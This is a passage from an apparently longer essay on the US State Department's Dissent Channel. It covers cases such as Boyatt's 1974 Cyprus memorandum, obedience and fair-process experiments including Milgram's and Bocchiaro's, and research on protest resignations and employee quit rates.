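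Purcell's experience suggests that fear of retaliation may also have contributed to the decline. He received the lowest performance rating of his career, a new ambassador asked Washington to transfer him, and he took early retirement. In 1978 the Foreign Service Grievance Board found that his superiors had penalised him for using the channel and ordered the poor ratings removed from his file. It declined to reprimand the ambassadors, on the grounds that they were political appointees and had no performance folders for a letter of reprimand. Officers who heard about the case could reasonably conclude that the rules would vindicate them only after their careers were over. John Reinertson, who had just finished a term as chair of the Open Forum, thought fear of retribution was a major cause of the falling numbers. Michael Armacost, the under secretary for political affairs, told Bird he did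 not know whether to blame fear or orthodoxy.

In 1984, the Sages' Group, an informal working group within the Open Forum, made the safety-valve criticism of the channel. Its members described a cynical, "some would say 'realistic,'" view of the channel as "merely a management tool for letting the system vent bottled-up pressures". They charged that neither the Secretary nor the under secretary ever saw dissent messages. Their 17 proposals would have moved the Open Forum out of the Policy Planning office and given its chair a separate budget and a seat at the Secretary's staff meetings. They also wanted both officials to read every message and direct the replies personally, and the Open Forum's classified journal to print the messages.

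These critics wanted to strengthen the channel, and they knew firsthand how it worked. At a meeting that June, the head of Policy Planning told members that the channel was working very well. George Shultz, the Secretary of State, arrived late and gave a short speech warning against leaks. By 1998 the written rules required Policy Planning to send every message to the Secretary immediately, which met one of the critics' complaints, but the same office still drafted the replies.

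### How a message loses force

Limited circulation can weaken a message before anyone has considered its argument. In 1994 Merry, an American diplomat in Moscow, wrote a long critique of US policy towards Russia that he wanted to send across the government. *The Long Telegram of the 1990s*, published by the National Security Archive, a research group that sues for the release of official documents, reports that he could not get clearance because the Treasury objected. He used the Dissent Channel instead, which kept the critique from being suppressed but limited it to a handful of readers inside the State Department.

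In 1975, the American ambassador to the United Arab Emirates similarly suggested a dissent message to his second-ranking diplomat, Samuel Peale. Peale was outraged that Washington planned to restore full relations with Sudan, where assassins had killed the American ambassador and a former colleague of Peale's. He had drafted an ordinary cable, but his ambassador thought it inappropriate for regular channels. The channel widened the audience for Purcell, whose embassy was holding back his reports. In Merry's case, and perhaps in Peale's, it gave superiors another place to put a disagreement they did not want in the regular cable traffic.

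A dissent message also does not force a policymaker to make a choice, though its author gets a reply. One experienced desk officer admitted to Bird that he does not read embassy cables when he is busy. He said that what makes a difference is an action memo, a paper written inside the department that requires a policymaker to tick a yes or no box.

Events can overtake a dissent message before the department answers it. An officer in Poland used the channel to predict that the government was about to impose martial law. The prediction came true so quickly that the department never answered. "What was the Department going to do," asked an officer who knew the case, "pat the guy on the back?" The officer in Poland had needed someone to act on the warning within days, but the procedure guaranteed only a considered answer.

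When replies do arrive, some only restate the policy. Peale's ambassador called the reply on Sudan "typically mealy-mouthed". History News Network's *Department of State's Dissent Channel Revealed* describes a 1974 message from the embassy in Honduras about "blatantly illegal" requests from visiting members of Congress, including requests to smuggle gemstones in a diplomatic pouch and to have embassy staff solicit women. The department responded that "current guidance...regarding Congressional travel is adequate". Several former employees told POGO that more recent replies might also just repeat the existing position. But a restatement is weak evidence that nobody considered the objection, since an official who considered it carefully and disagreed might write much the same reply.

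The Open Forum had little power to improve such replies. When Reinertson thought the department had inadequately answered a dissent on Polish sanctions, he wrote directly to the Secretary. The special assistant to the head of Policy Planning complained that Reinertson had not shown the memo to the office first.

When a good argument fails, classification prevents colleagues who might have supported it from citing it, and may even prevent the author from keeping a copy. The department refused to give Merry a copy of his own message, arguing that releasing dissents would give later authors the wrong incentive. The National Security Archive eventually obtained the message through a lawsuit.

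### Boyatt's Cyprus memorandum

Thomas Boyatt's dissent is the best-documented case of these problems, though the usual account of it is not quite accurate. Boyatt, who spoke Greek and had served in Cyprus, became the State Department's director of Cypriot affairs in 1971. Cyprus had been independent since 1960 and had a Greek majority of about 80 per cent and a Turkish minority. Greece and Turkey were both American allies in NATO. By early 1974 Boyatt believed that the military junta in Athens was helping extremists who wanted to overthrow the Cypriot president, Archbishop Makarios. He was sure that Turkey would invade if they succeeded.

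Boyatt described his response in a 1992 talk to fellow diplomats, published as *Ambassador Thomas D. Boyatt* (1998). In February 1974 he drafted an instruction for the American ambassador in Athens, Henry Tasca, to tell General Dimitrios Ioannides, who controlled the junta, that the United States opposed any move against Makarios. A deputy assistant secretary refused to clear it. Boyatt softened the text and tried again, then had the same argument with the assistant secretary and the under secretary. They told him nobody in Washington wanted to offend the Greek government. The navy hoped to base a fleet near Athens, and the CIA had a long-standing relationship with Ioannides.

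The State Department finally sent Tasca a weakened instruction, which he rejected. It sent another in early July. Tasca left on holiday, and his deputy left the job of delivering it to a more junior colleague, who gave the message to a Greek Orthodox bishop said to know some of the generals. On 15 July Greek officers overthrew Makarios. Turkey invaded before the end of the month.

Boyatt had thus made his famous prediction through the normal system of drafts and clearances, where it was ignored. He wrote his Dissent Channel memorandum, *Critique of the Substantive Handling of the Cyprus Crisis* (1974), on 9 August, after the coup and the first stage of the invasion. It responded to a request from Kissinger, by then Secretary of State, for views on the handling of the crisis, including dissenting ones. Later accounts tend to confuse the warnings with the memorandum, which makes it look as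 though Boyatt sent his forecast through the Dissent Channel and was ignored there.

Boyatt spent much of the memorandum arguing about what had gone wrong. He complained that the CIA was telling reporters it had given warning of the coup, although one of its summaries from about that time had reported that Ioannides would not intervene. He argued that a strong message to Ioannides would have prevented the crisis, and that pressure on Athens to remove the man it had installed in Cyprus could have prevented the invasion, but he admitted that he could prove neither claim.

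The rest concerned a decision that was still open. Turkish troops then held a wedge of territory between the northern port of Kyrenia and the capital, Nicosia, and Turkey was still sending reinforcements. Boyatt warned that partition would leave Greece and Turkey with a permanent quarrel. He proposed that Turkey withdraw most of its forces in exchange for Turkish Cypriot self-government within a federation. He thought this would take "maximum pressure on Turkey".

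Samuel Lewis, the deputy director of Policy Planning, replied on 9 December, exactly four months after Boyatt's memorandum, with several pages of argument and an apology for the delay. The surviving documents thus contradict Bird's account that the department took five months to respond and then merely acknowledged receipt. Lewis wrote that the Secretary had had the opportunity to consider the memorandum, but did not say that he had considered it. He summarised Boyatt's case fairly and conceded that nobody would claim the policy had been perfect, but he disputed the case. He argued that the peace on Cyprus before the coup had rested on second-class status for Turkish Cypriots, and that pressure on Athens might have left the United States caught between an enraged Turkey and a more entrenched junta, with important bases in both countries at risk.

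Lewis's reply was serious, which counts against the claim that nobody engages with dissent messages, but it also shows how little a serious reply can matter. Turkey had by then gone on to occupy the northern third of Cyprus. Lewis assured Boyatt that the department was now following "essentially the course you recommend", but he rejected maximum pressure on Turkey, the part of the recommendation that would have required a different policy. Boyatt had also been wrong about some things. He had doubted that Turkey could take much more land, or that large numbers of people could be moved, without a war between Greece and Turkey, but both happened without one.

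Boyatt lost his job as director long before the reply came. Bird dates his removal to within days of the dissent, and Gurman writes that Kissinger had him removed almost immediately after reading it. The timing makes the memorandum a likely cause, but Boyatt had already spent six months arguing with his superiors, and they may have wanted him gone for that too.

In 1975 a House committee investigating intelligence failures, chaired by Otis Pike of New York, learned of the memorandum and summoned Boyatt, its author. In his account (2011), Boyatt recalls telephoning Lawrence Eagleburger, a senior colleague, who told him to refuse to appear. Boyatt went anyway. He followed the department's guidelines, which at first barred him from answering any questions and later let him answer only on matters with a low classification. He could not afford a lawyer. He appeared twice and each time told the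 committee what his instructions were. Pike lost patience with the department and subpoenaed the memorandum.

Kissinger refused to hand over Boyatt's memorandum, saying that junior officials needed protection from political attack. He offered instead an "amalgamation" that mixed Boyatt's text with the views of other dissenters. Pike objected that nobody could tell from it whether an opinion ["comes from the doorman or the ambassador"], but his committee voted eight to five to accept it. According to Boyatt, Policy Planning had cut up his memorandum and scattered the pieces among "other drivel" to disguise it. In his 2023 House Foreign Affairs Committee statement, *On Dissent in Foreign Policy*, he scoffed at the idea that Kissinger was shielding him and wrote that any retribution would come from the State Department.

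Pike's objection was a good one. The dissent was damaging to Kissinger because it came from the official in charge of Cyprus, which made it evidence about what the government knew. The rule protecting dissenters' identities hid that fact, and it did not help Boyatt, because the committee already knew who he was and his superiors had already moved him. The public could not read the text for more than 30 years.

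Boyatt's career survived because colleagues looked after him. The director general of the Foreign Service sent him on a year of study, and Boyatt later realised he was being "laundered" for future use. He then became deputy head of the embassy in Chile, and later ambassador to Upper Volta and Colombia. Almost three decades after the crisis, Kissinger told a lunch for retired diplomats that Boyatt had written "a prescient memorandum that did not receive the attention it deserved".

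Boyatt still sees value in the channel. In *What If I Disagree?* (2011), he argues that dissent must be institutionalised to be effective in a bureaucracy, and he credits both the formal rules and the informal network that rescued him. The Nation quotes him as saying that the channel "helps to defuse the inevitable tensions policy disagreements generate", which is close to its critics' complaint. He has also written that keeping his dissent inside the department has haunted him.

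### Messages that had some effect

An officer in Panama used the channel to warn that the Pan American Highway was dangerous for American travellers and to suggest putting up signs. The signs went up. Bird, who pieced together more than twenty dissents from dozens of interviews, mentions this as the only one on his list that changed policy.

That is a little harsh given his own evidence, because the same article opens with another partial success. The officer in Geneva who objected to voting against all new United Nations spending found an ally in Elliott Abrams, the assistant secretary for humanitarian affairs. The official who made the rule fought back, and the dispute went twice to two of the department's most senior officials. They kept the rule but let the ambassador to the UN make exceptions. The change was small, but the department made it in response to the message.

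Under Carter, junior officers at the US mission to the UN dissented from a decision to vote for seating the Khmer Rouge as Cambodia's delegation. Don McHenry, a senior diplomat there who later became ambassador, disagreed with them but thought their argument was reasonable and helped them redraft it. The new version persuaded Cyrus Vance, the Secretary of State. The department's Asia specialists then worked hard to change his mind back, arguing that unseating the Khmer Rouge would alienate friendly governments in the region and reward Vietnam for invading. The United States kept to its original decision. Even so, the Secretary had read the message and been ready to act on it, and his officials had to defend a decision they had treated as settled. This is hard to reconcile with the view that all dissent messages are filed and ignored.

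In early 2013 David Holmes, a diplomat working on South Asia, sent a message arguing that the way the department divided responsibility for Afghanistan and Pakistan among its offices hindered American diplomacy. The diplomats' association gave him an award and credited his dissent with prompting leaders to reassess their approach. Its president told POGO that the message had gone "all the way to the secretary of state". A press report said that the Obama administration planned to dismantle the special representative's office that Holmes had criticised, and the Trump administration eventually ended the position. This is the best recent example on the public record of a dissent message that may have led to change. It is hard to know how much was due to Holmes, since other people may have wanted the same change and the association credited him while explaining why it gave him a prize.

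A diplomatic security specialist, Elzar Camper, had a more modest success in 2017. The department's leadership thanked him for a message about vetting visa applicants but did not engage with his main concerns. But his bureau used some of his recommendations as talking points with the National Security Council. The Congressional Research Service also notes that a 1992 message on Bosnia has received credit for helping bring about the 1995 peace agreement, but the message leaked, so the channel may not deserve the credit.

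Nobody can calculate a success rate from these cases. Prize committees and dissenters publicise the successes, while the best-known failures are famous because a disaster followed. Most of the 404 messages fall into neither group. The known cases do show that the Dissent Channel has occasionally changed something, usually a rule or an administrative arrangement, and at least once came close to changing a major foreign policy decision.

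### The channel in recent years

Antony Blinken, Secretary of State under President Biden, said in 2021 that he was "reading and responding to every dissent", which the Sages' Group had asked for 37 years earlier. In December 2023 Eric Rubin, a former president of the diplomats' association, called the channel "healthier now than at any point in my 38-year career". Government Executive's *State Dept. employees praise Biden administration for encouraging dissent* reported his remark, which he made on a panel with Berndt and Holzer. Rubin had used the channel himself, helping to draft a dissent on Bosnia in the 1990s. However, none of the speakers could show from public records that policy had changed.

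Under Blinken, the department also agreed to let members of Congress see a message about the withdrawal from Afghanistan. *Blinken's Breach of Faith*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative, called this a surprising betrayal of the department's tradition. Kissinger had defended the same tradition against Pike.

In 2025 and 2026 the channel still formally existed, although new diplomats may no longer hear about it in training. USAID employees could also use the channel, so it lost many potential users when the agency was dismantled, which a dissent message had failed to stop. The department does not publish yearly counts, and the historians' average stops at 2017, so outsiders cannot tell whether the remaining staff are writing more dissents or fewer.

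## Does having objected make people more willing to go along?

The State Department's archives contain dissent messages and some of the replies, but little about how dissenters felt afterward. Critics assume that officials who have objected to a policy find it easier to carry out. Psychologists have tested parts of this idea since the 1960s, usually in studies of other questions.

### Protest and obedience in Milgram's laboratory

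In the early 1960s the Yale psychologist Stanley Milgram recruited members of the public for what he told them was research on memory. As *Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity* describes, each volunteer played a "teacher" who had to give another man, the "learner", an electric shock whenever the learner failed to recall a word pair. The shocks rose in 15-volt steps to 450 volts, but they were fake and the learner was Milgram's accomplice. In the baseline version, every volunteer went to at least 300 volts and 65 per cent went to 450.

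Many volunteers protested while they obeyed. In *Obedience to Authority* (1974), Milgram argued that such protests could either lead to refusal or help people keep obeying. A volunteer who had voiced private doubts could build on that first disagreement by threatening to stop and finally refusing, though only a minority got that far. But dissent could also be "a valve that allows the subject to blow off steam" without changing course. Volunteers who objected protected their self-image by publicly declaring themselves against hurting the man, and they kept their relationship with the experimenter intact by continuing to give the shocks.

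Milgram thought some quieter gestures had the same effect. A few volunteers pressed the switch for about a twentieth of a second instead of the usual half-second, and told him afterwards that this had asserted their humanity. Milgram thought it mainly eased their consciences. Others stressed the right answer when reading out the choices, hoping the learner would take the hint.

One exchange in the book closely resembles a dissent message and its reply. At 375 volts, a worried volunteer said the learner had stopped answering and asked the experimenter to check on him, but the experimenter refused. The volunteer asked whether the experimenter accepted all responsibility, was told that he did, and continued to 450 volts. Milgram noticed that volunteers became visibly less tense after such assurances. In this case, the relief probably came from the experimenter's answer rather than from objecting.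 If officials react the same way, a superior's reply that "I have considered your view and the decision is mine" may do more to secure their cooperation than the chance to write the memo did.

Milgram interpreted the volunteers' complaints as a safety valve. He never compared volunteers who could complain with volunteers who could not, so he could not tell whether those who complained would have stopped sooner if they had been unable to speak.

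Matthew Hollander, a sociologist, later transcribed recordings of 117 of Milgram's participants and studied what they said and did when the experimenter told them to go on. According to *The six forms of resistance shown by participants* (Jarrett, 2015), he found three implicit kinds of resistance (hesitation, exclamations and nervous laughter) and three explicit ones (addressing the learner, questioning or warning the experimenter, and saying that they wanted to stop). In a University of Wisconsin–Madison release (2015), Hollander noted that people who eventually defied the experimenter used some of the same methods as people who eventually complied.

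Some obedient participants did resist in words, which supports one part of Milgram's account. Of those who went all the way to 450 volts, 19 per cent said outright at least once that they wanted to stop. The other 81 per cent never said this, so most obedient participants did not need this form of objection to keep going.

Among the defiant participants, 98 per cent said that they wanted to stop. The gap between 98 and 19 per cent is partly a matter of definition, so it does not by itself show that objecting leads to refusal. Participants usually quit by announcing that they were quitting, which presumably counts as an attempt to stop. A fairer test would measure how many of the people who objected early later refused.

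According to Jarrett, only the defiant participants addressed the learner directly. That cannot be true of everyone Milgram studied, because the man who worried at 375 volts called out to ask whether the learner was all right and then obeyed to the end. Still, it is plausible that people who treated the learner as having a say found it easier to stop.

Dominic Packer's 2008 meta-analysis of eight of Milgram's experiments, *Identifying Systematic Disobedience in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, suggests the same thing. In all eight, people were most likely to quit at 150 volts, when the learner first asked to be released. Experiments with more refusals at 150 volts also had lower obedience overall, but refusals at other points did not show this pattern. The learner's increasingly loud expressions of pain were not connected with refusal in this way. Packer concluded that the people who quit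 thought the learner's right to end the experiment overrode the experimenter's orders.

This is a problem for the valve theory. If strain drives people to refuse, and dissent keeps them obedient by lowering the strain, refusals should have become more common as the learner's suffering got worse. The most sensitive people may have already left by then, which would hide the effect of later screams. But the simpler explanation is that refusal depended on a judgement about who had the right to decide, which an outlet for feelings would not change much.

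The timing also matters. Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, reports that 79 per cent of Milgram's participants who went past 150 volts continued to the end. For this reason, Burger stopped at 150 volts when he ran a safer version of the experiment with 70 adults in 2006. Obedience was only slightly lower than in the 1960s. A procedure that gets people past the moment when they are most likely to refuse could therefore affect everything they do afterwards. A dissent channel might have this effect if an official carries out a policy during the 60 working days that a reply may take, but Milgram's volunteers had no comparable procedure.

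Another difficulty is that not all of Milgram's participants believed the shocks were real. Perry (2019) used his questionnaires and interviews to study how far they trusted the set-up, after other scholars had found reactions ranging from scepticism to belief. A volunteer who suspected that the learner was acting had less reason to stop, and may have protested because the role seemed to require it. Such a volunteer's behaviour does not show how people comply against their conscience.

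### Reporting the experimenter and obeying him anyway

*To defy or not to defy* (Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange, 2012) describes the experiment closest to a dissent channel. In it, 149 students at the VU University in Amsterdam could obey an unethical request, refuse it or report it to a higher authority.

A stern, formally dressed experimenter first asked each student to name some fellow students. He then described a study in Rome that had kept six people in complete isolation, unable to see or hear anything. All of them had panicked, some had hallucinated, and the researchers had ignored two who begged to stop. He wanted to repeat the study on students, whose brains might be more vulnerable. The student's job was to write a message persuading the friends they had named to take part. The message had to sound enthusiastic, include at least two words from a list that included "exciting"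 and "superb", and leave out the dangers.

The experimenter also explained that a university committee was still deciding whether to approve the research and wanted to hear from students. He left the student alone for three minutes to think, then for another seven in a second room with a computer, a stack of the committee's forms and a mailbox. To object anonymously, a student only had to tick a box on a form and put it in the mailbox.

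The researchers counted 114 students who wrote the message and reported nothing, 21 who refused to write it and 14 who reported the experimenter. Nine of those 14 had also written the message, and five had refused. So nine students, or 6 per cent of the total, behaved as critics of dissent channels describe, reporting the study to the proper authority as unethical and still helping to recruit their friends for it.

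When the figures are regrouped by whether students wrote the message, 7 per cent of the 123 who wrote it filed a report, compared with 19 per cent of the 26 who refused. Students who objected were somewhat more likely than the rest to refuse, which does not suggest that the reporting channel weakened resistance. But with only 14 reports, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the students who felt most strongly may have been more inclined both to report and to refuse.

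The experiment had no group without the forms. If Bocchiaro and colleagues had hidden the mailbox from half the students, they could have seen whether more of that half refused. The nine who reported and complied might have refused if they had had no other way to object, or they might have written the message anyway and told no one. In the second case the channel did some good, because the committee received nine warnings it would not otherwise have had.

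Most of the people who complied in Amsterdam, 114 of them, did not object, even though they could have done so anonymously and with almost no effort. Some said they cooperated because the experimenter expected it or because it was simply the task. People who already feel that someone else is responsible have little need for the comfort of filing a complaint. Those who refused were not much drawn to the forms either. According to the researchers, most of them decided in the first room and then lost interest in what was happening around them, so some may have barely noticed that they could also report the experimenter.

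People are poor at predicting how they would behave in this situation. When the researchers described it to 138 other students, 64.5 per cent predicted that they would report the experimenter, and fewer than 4 per cent expected to obey. An organisation that asks its staff whether they would use a dissent channel should probably not trust the answers much.

Obedience also depends a good deal on the task. In an earlier experiment, Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2010), in *Defying unjust authority*, told people to make increasingly hostile comments to someone who kept failing a test. Only 30 per cent followed the instructions throughout. Insulting a person who is present is presumably harder than writing a misleading email, and most official duties are more like writing the email.

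### Why a say can satisfy people who lose

Other researchers have repeatedly found that when someone in authority invites people to speak, those who have a say consider the procedure fairer than those who don't, even if the decision goes against them. Psychologists call this the fair-process effect.

People may value a say because it could get them a better result, or because being asked shows that the decision-maker respects them. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley separated these explanations in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990). They gave 179 undergraduates a work task and set each of them a goal. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter fixed the goal, some could give it only afterward, when it could no longer change the goal, and the rest had no say.

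Students who spoke before the decision rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it fairer than those who never spoke did. The researchers also found that a feeling of control over the decision explained only part of the benefit of having a say.

This is the best experimental support for the critics' psychological claim, because the students who spoke too late had no influence and still rated the process more highly for having spoken. Their position was similar to that of a diplomat who objects to a policy already in force. But they rated the process lower than the students who spoke in time did, so an organisation that wants its staff to feel fairly treated has a reason to hear them before it decides.

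People may not have to speak for a dissent channel to affect them. *Action or opportunity*, a thesis from Rice University, describes an experiment in which some of 100 undergraduates had an opportunity to give their views and the others did not. Having the opportunity predicted how fair they thought the procedure was, but using it did not. One experiment of this size cannot settle the matter, but the result fits the suggestion that a channel as little used as the State Department's must work mainly on people who never write to it. If so, critics are wrong to picture an angry author who calms down while drafting a memo.

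The same students were more likely to speak if they thought it would make a difference. A channel with a reputation for changing nothing should therefore attract fewer messages, which may be another reason the numbers are low.

The decision-maker's manner matters too. In *Beyond 'Voice'*, Bies examined how people respond when a decision-maker justifies a decision and seems sincere. Justification affects how fair people think the process was, apart from any effect of having had a say. So the department's replies to dissent messages ought to matter. A reply that restates the policy provides very little justification, whereas the reply Thomas Boyatt received on Cyprus gave several pages of argument.

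This doesn't mean that people come to agree with the decision. *An integrative framework* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996), a review of the field, cites research in which people's satisfaction with a result depended more on whether the result was fair, while their opinion of the institution depended more on whether the procedure was fair. A diplomat who gets a courteous hearing may therefore still think the policy is a disaster but think better of the State Department. Critics of the channel may see this as a problem, because a good opinion of the department is a reason to stay in it and follow its orders.

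Most of these experiments, however, measured opinions about fairness, not what people then agreed to do. They also usually concerned the participants' own interests, such as pay or workload. Most people can accept losing a fair argument about their own workload, but it is less clear that a polite hearing would reconcile them to helping with a policy they believe will get other people killed.

### When a hearing makes people angrier

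Hildreth, Moore and Blader found that people who have a say come to expect to get what they want. This expectation may explain some of the goodwill people feel while they wait for an answer, and why that goodwill could disappear when the answer is no.

Robert Folger, who did much of the early work on the fair-process effect, also studied how it fails. His *Distributive and Procedural Justice* (1977) examined people who were paid an unfair share for their work. Some could tell the person who divided the money what they thought of the split, and others could not. Their reactions depended on how the payments changed over time as well as on whether they had a say. Two years later, Folger and three colleagues published *Effects of "Voice" and Peer Opinions on Responses to Inequity*, in which some underpaid participants also learned what a peer thought of the pay. Having a say could make people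 more content with a poor result. But if they learned that the peer also thought the pay was unfair, those who had spoken up could end up more resentful than those who had not, a reaction researchers call the frustration effect.

Someone who writes a dissent message alone and in confidence may never hear that colleagues agree, and can put the rejection down to an honest difference of opinion. Folger's results on the peer's role suggest that this isolation keeps the dissenter calmer, which fits James C. Scott's point about carnivals.

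Workplace research on pseudo-voice points in a similar direction. In *When Employees Stop Talking and Start Fighting* (2012), Gerdien de Vries, Karen Jehn and Bart Terwel surveyed employees and found that those who thought their managers were only pretending to want their opinions spoke up less and had more conflict within their work groups. A survey cannot show what caused what, and employees already in conflict may have judged their managers more harshly. But the results give no reason to think that sham consultation keeps people quiet and cooperative once they see through it.

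The research suggests that a dissent channel pacifies people only as long as they believe somebody is listening. This is a problem for critics who claim that the channels both turn objections into paperwork and pacify the people who object. Elizabeth Shackelford, who compared the State Department's channel to a shredder, was clearly not pacified by it. If most of her colleagues agreed with her, the channel could hardly have been keeping them content.

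Both claims can still be true of different people. New recruits may trust the official description while disappointed veterans do not. Secrecy would help maintain this difference, because staff who cannot read old messages and replies have no good way to find out how the department handled those messages. An empty procedure might then reassure each new group of employees for some years.

### Moral credit and letting off steam

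Another possible mechanism is moral licensing, the idea that people who have done something good feel they have earned the right to do something less good. On this view, an official who has written a brave memo objecting to a policy might feel less troubled about carrying it out.

Benoît Monin and Dale Miller began this line of research with *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (2001), which reports three experiments. In one, participants who had a chance to reject blatantly sexist statements were later more willing to say that a stereotypically male job would suit a man better. They apparently worried less about seeming prejudiced once they had shown that they were not. In another experiment, the effect appeared even when the people judging the second choice did not know about the first. Moral credit might therefore work without an audience, which matters for secret memos.

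In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (2015), Irene Blanken, Niels van de Ven and Marcel Zeelenberg combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants to test whether people behave worse after doing something good. They found a small average effect of 0.31 standard deviations, which means that a person who had just done something good would behave worse than a person who had not about 59 times out of 100. Even this estimate may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish positive results. When Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott reanalysed the evidence in 2019 using two methods of correcting for this bias, one gave an effect of 0.18 and the other an effect of about zero.

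Individual studies have also replicated poorly. In 2014 Blanken and her colleagues tried three times to reproduce a well-known experiment in which people who wrote about their own good qualities then gave less to charity. None of the attempts confirmed the original result, although the largest had more than 900 participants.

Applying moral licensing to dissent also requires a further inference, because in the typical experiment the good deed and the later lapse are separate, so the good deed can excuse the lapse. An official who objects to a policy and then implements it contradicts the objection directly. Many people dislike being inconsistent, so having written "this policy is wrong" could make the policy harder for them to carry out. Milgram allowed for something like this when he described an early objection as a possible step toward a stronger one.

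The oldest and most popular explanation, an everyday version of Coser's safety valve, is that objecting vents anger. Research has given this account of anger little support. Sophie Kjærvik and Brad Bushman combined 154 studies with 10,189 participants in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Anger Management Activities That Increase or Decrease Arousal* (2024). Activities that calm the body, such as deep breathing and meditation, reduced anger by about 0.63 standard deviations on average. Activities that excite it, such as hitting a bag or jogging, had almost no effect overall.

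Writing a careful memorandum at the State Department is different from hitting a bag and may well be calming, so the review does not show that objecting leaves people as angry as before. It does undermine the idea that anger builds up like steam and goes down when people express it forcefully. If writing a dissent message reduces anger, the reason is probably that the author has to slow down and construct an argument, or that someone replies. Most of this criticism does not apply to Milgram's version, since he thought that protest mainly protected people's opinion of themselves rather than relieving their anger.

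### Which explanation fits, and does it fit officials?

Of these mechanisms, the fair-process effect has the best evidence. Researchers have found it many times, and Lind and his colleagues showed that it does not depend entirely on having influence. The effect suggests that a dissent channel may increase cooperation mainly by making the organisation look fair, including to people who never use it. Milgram's idea that objecting protects a person's self-image is plausible and fits what some of his participants did, but nobody isolated it in these experiments. The evidence for moral licensing is weak, and for letting off steam it is weaker still.

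Fair-process research shows that people who have had a say often think better of the procedure. Even this doesn't establish the critics' conclusion that objecting makes people more willing to carry out something they believe is wrong. To test that, an experimenter would have to offer a channel for objections to some participants at random, withhold it from others, and count the refusals in each group. The Amsterdam design could do this with one small change.

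Career officials also differ from laboratory volunteers in ways that could push the results in either direction. A student in Amsterdam could say no once, without penalty, and never see the experimenter again, while a diplomat who refuses an order may lose a profession, a pension and a circle of friends. This should make officials more likely to comply whether or not they have objected, so less of their compliance would be due to the channel.

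Training and selection probably also have some effect. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, a brain-imaging experiment, tested 53 military officer cadets who received orders to shock another person. In the two parts of the session, 62 and 66 per cent of them refused at least a tenth of the time, compared with 75 and 71 per cent of civilians in earlier research. The cadets were somewhat more obedient, but all of them refused at least once. Diplomats have neither military training nor a student's freedom to walk away, and might fall in between, though this is a guess.

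Officials also have much longer to think than Milgram's volunteers, who had a few seconds between shocks, with the experimenter standing nearby. An official may spend weeks on a dissent message and consult colleagues and family. Protests blurted out under pressure are therefore a poor guide to how a considered memo affects its author. Writing one could settle the author's conscience more thoroughly, or turn a vague unease into a firm conviction.

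Belonging to an organisation probably strengthens the fair-process effect. If people value a say partly because it shows respect, it should mean more from an organisation they have served for 20 years than from an experimenter they met that morning. James Thomson, for example, admitted how much he had enjoyed being called a "favorite dove". But long service also shows officials how the organisation treats objections, which a student cannot learn in a single session. Arthur Purcell's colleagues could see what happened to him after he used the channel in 1977. An official who has watched several such cases is less likely to mistake an invitation to object for a willingness to listen, so the frustration effect may predict what that official does next better than the fair-process effect does.

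## Do internal channels keep dissenters from resigning or going public?

A dissent channel could affect resignations and public disclosures differently, because an official can resign without saying why, or stay and leak a document to a newspaper. If a channel persuades unhappy officials to stay, leaks might fall because those officials feel heard, or rise because more discontented people still have access to secrets.

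On both questions, people who object are hard to compare with people who don't, and employers that set up channels differ from those that don't. A considerate employer may offer both a complaints procedure and good pay, and its staff may stay for the pay. An employer in trouble may open a channel because people are already quitting. No foreign ministry is known to have tested a channel by offering it only to randomly chosen staff, but economists have run a similar experiment in Indian clothing factories.

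### Protest resignations were rare before the channel existed

In *Resignation in Protest* (1975), Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck measured how often senior officials who resigned protested publicly. They classed resigners as protesters if they had made clear public criticisms under their own names between six months before leaving and two years after. Shapiro (1976), in *Book Review*, reports that 8.7 per cent of the American officials who resigned in the twentieth century met this test, compared with 53.8 per cent in Britain.

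The State Department opened its Dissent Channel only four years before Weisband and Franck's book appeared, so the channel cannot explain why American officials had left so quietly for most of the century. Weisband and Franck blamed an ethic of "team play" and the penalty for breaking it. Among Americans, 11.8 per cent of those who protested returned to government, compared with 35.8 per cent of those who left quietly. Only 3 per cent of protesters regained a post as good as the one they had left, compared with 20 per cent of quiet resigners. British protesters faced no such penalty, since 45.2 per cent of them returned to an equal or higher post, compared with 41.7 per cent of quiet resigners. British ministers could also speak from their seats in Parliament. James Thomson thought the lack of this advantage made the effectiveness trap stronger in Washington.

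Some of the percentages are based on small numbers. The American ones are consistent with a group of 34 protesters, of whom four returned to government and one regained an equivalent job. If that is the right group, different outcomes for a few people would have changed the result considerably. The difference between the two British groups is too small to mean much.

Shapiro doubted that any count could settle the matter, because people resign and return for many reasons. A protester may not return because another party has taken power, or because the experience has put them off government. The definition would also, oddly, count Thomas Jefferson as a quiet resigner. He left George Washington's cabinet in 1793, kept his criticism private for two years and then led the opposition party to power.

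The count's biggest limitation for testing the diversion claim is that it omits officials who objected and stayed, so it cannot show whether objecting replaced resigning. It does suggest that critics should be careful about what they think a channel prevents. If a channel had persuaded a typical American resigner to stay, it would usually have prevented a resignation that was never explained to the public.

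William Watts, the staff secretary of the National Security Council, resigned over the invasion of Cambodia, before the Dissent Channel existed. In 2024 a newsletter on diplomatic history republished a 1995 interview with him. In a CovertAction Magazine article about resignations over American wars from Vietnam to Gaza, the writer admitted never having read about Watts's resignation.

### Do people who can complain stay longer?

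Studies of ordinary workplaces give better evidence about who stays. In 1986 Daniel Spencer compared 111 general hospitals and found that those with more ways for employees to voice dissatisfaction kept more of their staff, whether or not they had a union. This fits the diversion claim, but hospitals with many such procedures may also be better places to work in other ways.

In a later study, *Employee Voice, Human Resource Practices, and Quit Rates* (2002), Batt, Colvin and Keefe tried to separate the effect of voice from that of pay and conditions, using a 1998 survey of American telecommunications workplaces. Unionised workplaces had lower quit rates, even after allowing for pay and many other employment practices. Quit rates were also lower where employees took part in problem-solving groups or ran their own teams. Non-union dispute procedures, which resemble a dissent channel more closely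 than a union does, had no apparent link to quitting.

Delery, Gupta and colleagues were more sceptical in *Unionization, Compensation, and Voice Effects on Quits and Retention*, a study of trucking companies. Unionised companies again lost fewer workers and had stronger voice procedures, but they also paid better. After the researchers accounted for pay and benefits, the link between unions and quitting was no longer statistically significant, and the voice procedures explained nothing further. The two studies disagree about unions, but neither found that a formal complaints procedure on its own kept people in their jobs.

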